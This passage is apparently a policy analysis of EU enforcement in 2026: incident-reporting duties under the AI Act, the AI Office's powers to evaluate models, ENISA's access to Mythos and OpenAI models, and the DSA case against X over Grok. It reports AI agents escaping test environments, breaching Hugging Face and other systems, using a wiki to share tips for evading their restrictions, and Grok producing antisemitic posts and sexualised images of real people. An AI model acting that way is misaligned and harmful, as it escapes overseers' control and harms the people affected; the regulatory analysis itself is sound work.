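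If the internal model came from a new pre-training run, Küsters's argument is much stronger. Even so, the early notification deadline and Article 55's mention of development risks suggest that some duties apply before release, at least for models that companies intend to sell. But a company that cancels a planned release may never become the model's provider. A company that withheld a model because it was too dangerous could then owe the AI Office less information than one that released it.

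Some internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Bird & Bird, this includes use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, and use that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that approves customers' refunds might meet either condition, but a model taking a hacking test probably meets neither unless the company also uses it for work like approving refunds.

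*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, analyses four readings of the Act that could bring more internal use within its scope. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, one of them would cover a company that makes an AI system available for its own use in the EU. Apollo Research also reads the research exclusion as ending with any deployment, including an internal one, so the exclusion would no longer cover a model that employees use for their daily work. Apollo acknowledges that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models.

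The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This rule seems aimed at companies that deliberately test a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world when they entered Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI had intended to run its test in a closed environment. A court might be reluctant to treat an accident as real-world testing.

The case for a duty to report is therefore strongest when a released model was involved. Bastians and Herbosch think this incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The clearest gap would be an incident involving only a model that the company trained in a new run and never released.

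### What if nobody can show any harm?

In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, Hennis (2026) found the wiki incident hard to fit within the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Filling a dormant wiki with messages also falls well short of serious harm to property.

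The closest category in the code is a cybersecurity breach, because the agents wrote on a site they were only allowed to read. That breach would be hard to call serious. The Next Web points out that the incident therefore has no obvious reporting deadline.

The wiki incident was still important evidence about risk. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must consider, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The OpenAI agents had used the wiki to share tips for evading their restrictions. A regulator would want to know about this, but the reporting duty depends on the harm an incident causes, not on what it reveals about the model.

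The code partly deals with this through "near misses", situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis points out that a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. Signatories send these documents to the AI Office, so the office might eventually learn about the incident. But the company first has to decide that the near miss changes its view of the risk, and the deadlines for incident reports don't apply.

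Hennis treats it as established that OpenAI reported the wiki incident, and suggests that it may have done so without being obliged to, because it had just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more and relying on a narrow definition would have looked bad. Companies can report incidents voluntarily, so a report, including the Hugging Face report, is weak evidence that the law required one.

| Test | Hugging Face | German-language wiki |
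|---|---|---|
| Did a released model take part? | Probably, if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market | Not publicly known |
| Did one of the harms in Article 3(49) result? | Uncertain; harm to property is the best candidate | None shown |
| Does a deadline in the code fit? | Five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach | None clearly |
| Did OpenAI have to report it? | Probably | Probably not |

### Proposals for better reporting rules

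Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise from pre-release tests. It could do this through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in commercial service.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Kara dated 18 September 2026, proposes broader changes. It recommends that governments:

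- make companies report near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the most serious cases;
- require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible;
- specify which data companies must preserve;
- try out "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports;
- make companies plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

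The EU rules already require a root-cause analysis, but the company writes it. GovAI objects that the rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI voluntarily allowed an outside investigation after the Hugging Face breach, but another company could refuse one.

Better identification of agents, as proposed, would let a victim such as Hugging Face alert the developer sooner, so the developer's reporting period would begin sooner. A stricter deadline would not change when that period begins.

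Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by e-mailing a general public inbox. They also report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

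The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same weakness as the EU definition. California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027, but they will use essentially the same definition as California, which no breakout so far has clearly met. Copying the shorter deadline would help the AI Office little if the incidents still fell outside its definition.

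A duty to report every near miss would have drawbacks. Tests of dangerous abilities are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a company that tests thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't. Küsters observes that warning signs spread across millions of test runs are hard to turn into useful alerts, even for the developer. The AI Office has a small staff and could easily miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

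A broad duty to report might also discourage companies from looking for problems. A safe harbour would reduce that risk by limiting the penalties for companies that report promptly. But if it were too generous, a company could avoid a fine for careless security by reporting the break-in that resulted.

A narrower rule could avoid much of this by requiring companies to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company's control, whether or not the model was released or caused measurable harm. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's three incidents and probably the wiki incident, but not the many failed attempts that never leave a test environment. It also would not cover deception or sabotage by a model inside the company, which may be just as important.

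The Commission can issue clearer guidance fairly quickly, and signatories could agree to report more under a revised code. To bind every provider to a broader definition of "serious incident", the EU would probably have to amend the Act, because neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can override Article 3(49).

### The Commission's position

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a view on whether either incident was legally reportable. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed an incident report in September but did not say which provision required it. The Commission also had not said whether the wiki agents ran on released models.

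The AI Office's actions suggest that it does not accept a complete exemption for internal tests. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, and its guidelines treat development before release as part of a model's lifecycle. But the Office may ask about an incident without considering it reportable.

If the investigations that Bloomberg expects focus on risk assessment during internal research, the Commission could find a breach without deciding what counts as a serious incident. It would still have to decide whether the Act covers the models involved.

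## Can the AI Office examine the models itself, and has it done so?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a provider's models, including their weights and the computers that run them. By early December it had not announced any evaluation under this power. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI by September, but it seems to have got access by agreement with the companies.

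The AI Office may still have tested models itself. Anyone can test the public version of a chatbot, and the office has hired contractors to assess frontier models. It needs the formal power to examine anything a company doesn't offer the public, such as a version without filters.

### How an evaluation works

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the answers to an information request were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

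The AI Office can investigate systemic risk without first sending an information request. It does not need an alert from the scientific panel either. Christoph describes an investigation as following such an alert, but the article says only that this applies "in particular" after one. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the office could probably have sought access to OpenAI's released models without sending questions first. It is less certain whether the office could demand an unreleased model, for the same reasons that it is unclear whether companies must report incidents involving one.

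An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The office consults the AI Board, which has no veto.
3. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It must give its reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
4. The office's staff, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, test the model.

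The Act mentions access to source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use a model. The procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 go much further, letting it ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Testers could, for example, stop an agent halfway through a task, change its instructions and see what it does next. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't spoil the test.

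The provider may have to switch off logging of the testers' activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise it could see which prompts the testers used and train the model to do well on them.

### Who may do the testing

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can find other experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement.

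Experts must be independent of AI providers. The Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider can object if it thinks an expert fails the criteria. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security, which is especially important if they handle a model's weights.

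These conditions are sensible, but they further reduce the already small number of evaluators available. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that few independent evaluators were qualified to assess frontier models. The most experienced have probably worked for the companies, since the companies have the models.

### What if a company refuses?

A provider that refuses access risks the Act's maximum fine for model providers, 3% of turnover or €15 million (Cornelißen). Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusing access, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such reduction.

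The procedural rules also let the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A refusal alone would probably not show that the risk was urgent, but it might if the company had also just disclosed that the model was attacking hospitals.

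The Commission has no right to enter a company's offices, so a company that would rather pay a large fine than give access to its model could delay an evaluation for a long time. But the delay would give the Commission a good reason to consider stronger measures.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The scientific panel's 60 experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk at EU level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

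The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for the panel's alerts. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority must support it, or 31 votes if the panel is full. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can gain time by asking for more information.

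The panel can more easily get questions sent to a company. A member appointed to lead a particular task can ask the office to request information, with the support of a third of the panel (20 members). The office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

No qualified alert from the panel is publicly known. When the European Commission described the panel's work in late November, it mentioned questions members had contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic, but no alert. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control should cover.

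This is only weak evidence that the panel has sent no alerts. Its secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations but can withhold them to protect trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests, and the rules on publication don't mention alerts separately. An alert about the break-ins would have achieved little by October, because the office was already questioning both companies. Alerts would be more useful for risks that the office had missed or didn't want to pursue.

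### How ENISA got access to Mythos and OpenAI's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar abilities became widespread. No EU body had access at first.

OpenAI was quicker, and offered the EU its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that spring. George Osborne, who presented the offer for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure were "properly defended", according to the IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

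In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the Parliament, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

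Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on secure access. They were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

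The US government then prohibited foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June, but that Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations.

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. It also had access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

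| Model | What is known about EU access | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI offered it in spring 2026 | None found |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ENISA had received it by 10 September | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA was testing it by 10 September | None found |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA was testing it by 10 September | Defensive use only |
| Mythos 5.1 | ENISA did not have it in September | Not applicable |

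The row for GPT-5.6-Cyber comes from Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It is unclear whether ENISA used the 5.5 version or whether OpenAI had replaced it before access began.

The terms for Mythos 5 are also incomplete. The Next Web noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because safeguards can hide a model's abilities.

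### Did that access rest on the AI Act?

Anthropic appears to have given access voluntarily, though the approach of August, when the Commission would gain the power to compel it, may have played a part. Anthropic made its offer two months before then. The access went to ENISA, which has no role of its own under Article 92, and Regnier credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". Article 92 would have required a decision requesting access, and the Commission did not mention one.

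The Next Web nevertheless presents ENISA's testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, and says Article 55 lets regulators examine models. But that power is in Article 92, while Article 55 sets duties for providers, and there is no sign that the Commission used Article 92 here. The Next Web is more accurate when it contrasts a voluntary arrangement that took five months with a regulator using its own powers.

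ENISA's access also had a different purpose from an Article 92 evaluation. ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, which presumably means finding flaws in European systems before attackers do. An Article 92 evaluation would examine whether Anthropic had assessed the model's risks properly and whether its safeguards worked. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a registry of Python software, during a misconfigured test. An AI Act evaluation could investigate that kind of behaviour, but ENISA might not learn why it happened by looking for flaws in European software.

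ENISA's findings could still help the AI Office. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the Parliament in June that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the office. The Commission has not said whether ENISA shares its findings with the office, or whether its agreements with the companies would allow that.

A formal request would not overcome a US restriction of this kind. If the US government prohibited foreigners from using a model, its developer could not give European testers access without breaking US law. The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine the company for complying with that law.

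### Staff and evaluation contracts

Published staff figures for the AI Office differ mainly because they cover different groups. Agence Europe reported Virkkunen's total for June 2026 as more than 140 people across the whole office, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. The Next Web says enforcement began with a team of 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units responsible for enforcement, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

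The office had trouble filling senior posts. In 2025 it still had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. It had more success with technical staff, and hired people from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Commission did not announce Alessandro Abate's appointment as adviser until the end of July 2026, more than a year and a half after applications closed. His research is on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, which suits the job. The Commission also lists him as a member of the scientific panel, on a page last updated in November. The panel's rules require members to be independent of AI companies but not of the AI Office, so holding both roles does not break them. But the panel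 would be a better check on the office if nobody worked for both.

The office also buys expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that it put out a €9.08 million tender for help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks. The tender had six lots, five for particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the hacking lot at €2 million and the lots for weapons and loss of control at €1.8 million each.

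The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons lot. The group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Other members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which had already won a US government contract for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). These organisations could give the office tests that the AI companies did not write. The contracts don't by themselves give anyone access to a company's internal models, so the Commission would still need the company's agreement or an Article 92 decision to get it.

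In July the European Commission announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are building a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, due by the end of 2026. ENISA and the Commission are also drafting a "blueprint" for access to advanced models, so that European organisations don't have to negotiate from scratch each time.

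### Complaints and whistleblowers

When enforcement began, the office had a complaint tool as well as its channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model. Any person or organisation can use the tool, but only to complain about AI systems that the office supervises, according to the Commission's announcement carried by 1848.

According to 高, businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity, among other things. If the Commission opens proceedings over such a complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the business give its views.

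The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for frontier safety. An employee might know that a company skipped a test or left an incident out of a report, which the office would struggle to learn from the company's documents. An outside researcher who finds agents misbehaving on somebody else's website has no obvious way to complain about the model itself, but could use the complaint tool if the agents belong to a system that the office supervises, or write to the office.

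The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or whether any of them led to an information request.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK built up its testing staff earlier. In early 2025 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the UK institute at over 150 people, compared with about 30 at the AI Office working on the AI Act. In June 2026 the office's safety unit had over 40 people, little more than a quarter of that earlier UK figure. The UK institute was also among the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, months before ENISA got Mythos 5. Techzine reports, though, that the UK institute did not have Mythos 5.1 in September either. The UK's experience suggests that companies will open their models to testers they consider competent, even if those testers lack the EU's legal powers. Farrell proposes adding UK-style technical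 expertise to those powers, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

### Is the office too small, or too dependent on the companies?

Critics have said for years that the office is too small. Voss wanted more than 200 staff working on the rules, and Pour Demain set a target of 160 for general-purpose models alone. Virkkunen, replying to the Parliament for the Commission, said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, that ENISA and a cybersecurity unit supported it, and that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August. In October she said that the EU's rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

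I find that answer convincing about the law but less convincing about the Office's capacity. The power to demand a model's weights is of little use without staff who can examine them. The safety unit presumably also has to read the companies' frameworks, model reports, incident reports and replies to information requests.

Still, the office's size probably doesn't explain why there has been no known evaluation. Few companies make systemic-risk models, and the office could start with one model and one risk, using contractors for much of the work. It may have wanted to read the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic first. That would have been reasonable in October, but it becomes harder to justify the longer the office has had the answers.

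The worry that the office depends on the companies seems better founded. As far as the public record shows, what the office knows about unreleased versions of models and internal tests comes from the companies. ENISA got models when the companies were ready to provide them, and it did not get Anthropic's newest one.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access would solve only part of this. Companies also decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Suppose a company runs a dangerous-capability test ten times, sees no failure and stops. An evaluator with full access could run it another thousand times, but somebody would still have to decide how many failures are too many. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without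 telling companies which ones to make.

Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the labs. The AI Office is looking at a related idea called "embedded evaluations", in which independent outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to an online workshop on the idea in January 2027. Participants will discuss whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, who should judge evaluators' qualifications, and how much a company may cut from their published findings. The July rules already let the Commission demand employee-level access for its own evaluations, so it doesn't have to settle all these questions before it examines a model.

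## Why did the Commission pursue Grok under the Digital Services Act?

The Commission's explanation is that the chatbot Grok is part of the social network X, which must assess and reduce the risks its service creates because it is a very large platform under the DSA. The Commission first said this in July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act placed any duties on model providers. It does not seem to have explained why it did not use the AI Act, so other suggested reasons, such as its lack of enforcement powers under that Act until August 2026, are inferences.

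### The antisemitic posts of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which has its own account on X and answers users there in public posts. In July 2025 some of those posts praised Adolf Hitler and attacked people with Jewish names, according to *Lessons from Grok* (Stuer, 2025), an article for the Renew Europe group in the European Parliament. *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Grok also said it was "sceptical" that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

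Poland's digital minister asked Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, to investigate Grok under the DSA. On 10 July the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that X had to assess the risks its platform posed, "including Grok", because Grok was integrated into it. The following Monday the Commission called in xAI representatives for a technical meeting, as Kolodny reported in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*.

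The Commission did not open a formal case over the posts. On 19 September it sent X a request for information about Grok, including questions about the posts, according to a Commission press release reproduced by IT-Online, a South African technology site. In November it contacted X again about hate speech from Grok. Regnier called the output "appalling" and said X had to act against risks relating to Grok, as Foo reported in *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). The AI Act's duties had by then applied for more than three months, but Regnier spoke about X's obligations, not xAI's as a model provider.

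These exchanges had no visible result, but after July 2025 X could hardly claim it did not know that the Commission expected its risk assessments to include Grok.

### The sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and have it undress that person or put them in a sexualised pose. Some of the people in the photos were children. The legal researcher Suzanne Vergnolle describes this in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

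Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Euronews reported that Grok generated millions of sexualised images of women and girls within weeks (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). The figures are compatible because the larger one also counts images of women.

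The figure of 23,000 is better treated as an estimate than a count, even though Vergnolle states it as a minimum, because an outside group would struggle to see every image or establish each person's age. The Commission was more cautious than Vergnolle about the legal status of the images, referring to content that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material. X should have much better data on what Grok produced, and the Commission can demand it.

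The Commission first reacted in public on 5 January 2026, when Regnier told reporters that Grok's "spicy mode" was "not spicy" but illegal, according to Dawn's *EU says ‘seriously looking’ into Musk’s Grok AI over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe that Regnier did not say whether the Commission would act against X, but mentioned the €120 million fine that X had received a month earlier for other breaches.

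Three days later the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*, this widened an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content but did not itself open a new case. X then limited image generation to paying subscribers. Regnier said that this did not end the Commission's inquiry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make illegal images but does not make those images legal.

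Political pressure grew during the month. *Musk’s Grok to learn next week about EU decision* (Newman, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were urging the Commission to use existing digital laws. In a letter to Virkkunen, Ireland's Labour Party (2026) welcomed her statement that X had to fix its AI tool quickly or the Commission would be "ready to strike" under the DSA. The Commission had publicly named the DSA as the law it would use before it opened its case.

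### What the investigation examines

The Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out what it is examining:

- whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being;
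- whether X took adequate measures to reduce those risks;
- whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before it introduced Grok functions that had a critical impact on the platform's risks.

The special report is separate from the risk assessments that very large platforms carry out every year. For example, a platform might plan to add a button that lets anyone edit anyone else's photos. If the button could greatly change the platform's risks, the platform has to study those risks and send its report to the Commission before launch. X might reply that a particular function only slightly extended what Grok could already do, so a dispute over what counts as a "critical impact" is likely.

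This part of the case should still be the easiest to decide, because X either sent a report before each launch or did not. It is harder to decide whether X's safeguards were good enough. The DSA requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and Grok's production of illegal images does not automatically show that X failed to meet that standard.

At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, meaning the software that decides which posts each user sees. X had published the new system's code six days earlier, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. After the switch, Grok technology could both create a harmful image and help decide how many people saw it, though the Commission has not said that the recommender promoted the images.

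The Commission can send X further questions, interview people and carry out inspections. It can also order interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. It ordered none in January, apparently because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

Before it can find a breach, the Commission has to send X its preliminary findings and let the company see the file and reply. It can then adopt a decision that orders X to fix the problem and fines it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission (2024) explained during its first case against X that it can also impose periodic penalties until a platform complies, and can supervise the remedy more closely afterwards. Alternatively, X can offer commitments, which the Commission can make part of a settlement.

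Opening the case also removed national regulators' powers under the DSA over the same suspected breaches, but Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, takes part because X has its EU base in Dublin. National authorities can still apply criminal law and data protection law.

### Which reasons explain the choice?

The Commission has stated only one of the five reasons below as a reason.

| Possible reason | Where it comes from |
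|---|---|
| Grok is part of X, and X must assess its risks | The Commission has said this since July 2025 |
| The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act | heise online inferred this in January 2026 |
| Some Grok models may have until August 2027 to comply | An inference from the AI Act's dates |
| The AI Act's duties concern the model, but the images spread through a platform | An inference, though close to the Commission's stated reason |
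| A case against X was already open | The Commission mentioned the connection but did not present it as a reason |

The Commission's lack of enforcement powers under the AI Act is enough to explain why it did not bring a formal case under that Act in January 2026. It would have had to wait another six months before it could compel xAI to answer questions or fine it, whereas the DSA already allowed it to do both to X.

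If this were the whole explanation, the AI Office might have taken up the images under the AI Act after August 2026. There is no public sign that it did, but that is only weak evidence of another reason, because the DSA case was by then six months old and a second case about the same images would have taken up scarce staff.

xAI released Grok 4 on 10 July 2025, according to PPC Land, about three weeks before the cut-off date. If the model was available in the EU from then, the August 2027 deadline applies to it and to later versions built on the same main training run. It is not publicly known which model produced the images, and it may not be the one that generates the chatbot's text.

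The later deadline for older models can't have mattered much in January 2026, since the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against newer models either. It has mattered more since August, because a company can still use it to resist an AI Act case about an older model. X cannot use it to resist a DSA case, because the DSA does not distinguish between models by age.

The Commission would have found an AI Act case awkward even with full powers. None of the Act's basic duties on model providers forbids a model to produce sexualised images, so the Commission would probably have had to rely on the duty to reduce systemic risks. That duty could cover serious effects on fundamental rights, but the Commission's usual examples of systemic risk are quite different.

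The DSA fits much better. It lists the spread of illegal content among the risks a very large platform must assess, and it applies to features such as a reply button or a recommender system as well as to the images. If a thousand people see an abusive image because Grok posted it publicly under the victim's photo, X's design causes much of the harm. Changing the model might stop Grok from making more such images, but the Commission would also want to know how quickly X removed the existing ones and whether it had recommended them to other users.

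This argument is limited because xAI made the model that produced the images, and better safeguards in the model could have prevented them from reaching X at all. The DSA can address weak safeguards indirectly, by treating them as a failure to reduce the platform's risks. The Commission's press release described Grok as a tool developed by "the provider of X", which makes it harder for X to blame a separate company.

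The Commission had been investigating X under the DSA since December 2023. It knew the company's risk assessments, had already sent questions about Grok, and described the new investigation as complementing and extending the old one. This would have made the DSA quicker to use, but the Commission didn't need an open case to investigate Grok. It opened a new investigation into Grok's functions and extended the old one only to cover the recommender system.

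The Commission probably used the DSA both because it fit the harm, a reason the Commission had relied on since the first antisemitic posts, and because no other EU law on AI models was enforceable in January 2026. Only the first reason would still have favoured the DSA in December 2026.

### Did the AI Office contact xAI under the AI Act?

No public source confirms that it did, either before or after August 2026.

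xAI's own staff took part in the July 2025 technical meeting, but the meeting is poor evidence of contact under the AI Act because it took place before the Act's duties began and while the Commission was speaking publicly about the DSA. Later contact is likely, because xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter and therefore owes the AI Office a safety framework and model reports. The Commission has not disclosed whether xAI sent them or held compliance dialogues with the office.

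xAI may also have received one of the formal requests of August 2026, whose recipients the Commission has not named. It was not among the five companies that Euractiv asked about them.

Even if xAI received a request in August, that would not show that the Commission had opened an AI Act inquiry into the images. Of the subjects Virkkunen described, monitoring after release is the most relevant to the images, because a company that monitors how people use its image tool should notice a surge in requests to undress children.

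### What X's own risk reports left out

Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X has produced under the DSA and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk or assessed it.

X could defend the omission by arguing that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle tested this argument by examining the legal and technical links between them. She found that Grok comes in three variants and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a "related system". The DSA requires platforms to assess both, so on her reading X had to include Grok.

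The first of the three reports may predate Grok, which launched in November 2023, after X became a very large platform that April. The omission from later reports is much harder to excuse, because X had been adding Grok to the platform in various ways since 2024. The annual reports also do not show whether X sent the Commission a special report before launching a particular function. The Commission should know whether it received one, but has not said.

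The reports also dealt narrowly with children's safety. According to Vergnolle, they concentrated on checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to X. These measures do little to protect a child who has never used X but whose photo an adult gives to Grok. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" and still classed its spread as low risk.

Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which would be very small for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The staffing figure comes from press accounts of internal documents, and the user figure is another outside estimate, but the Commission can check both with X.

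Vergnolle uses these findings to question whether the EU needed another law. In an article published on 3 December 2026, the day after the AI Act's new ban on "nudification" systems began to apply, she suggests that enforcing existing rules vigorously might be better. If the Commission can't obtain meaningful consequences over child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, she expects it to struggle even more with disputed risks such as disinformation or addictive design.

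Her argument is strong for Grok on X. Before the images appeared, the DSA already required the platform to look for this kind of risk, and a new ban would not have made X's reports more complete. Her argument is weaker for tools outside the large platforms. A small app that undresses people in photos may never have enough users for the DSA's risk duties to apply, whereas the new ban covers AI systems that generate such content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU can also enforce the ban while pursuing the DSA case.

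The Commission seems willing to penalise weak risk assessments, judging by two other DSA cases described in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about e-commerce instead of the risks of Temu's own service. In preliminary findings, it also called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". X will find it difficult to defend having no assessment of Grok when the Commission found even Temu's general one inadequate.

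### The €120 million fine and the US government

The fine that X received on 5 December 2025 was not about Grok. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which came out of the investigation it had opened in December 2023, the Commission penalised three other breaches:

- the blue checkmark, which misled users about whether X had verified an account;
- X's inadequate public database of advertisements;
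- barriers that kept researchers from using public data.

The decision came only weeks before the image scandal, so people can easily confuse the two. The Commission had not fined X over Grok by early December 2026.

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the earlier breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reported that the plan satisfied the Commission for the time being. The approval did not settle the Grok investigation.

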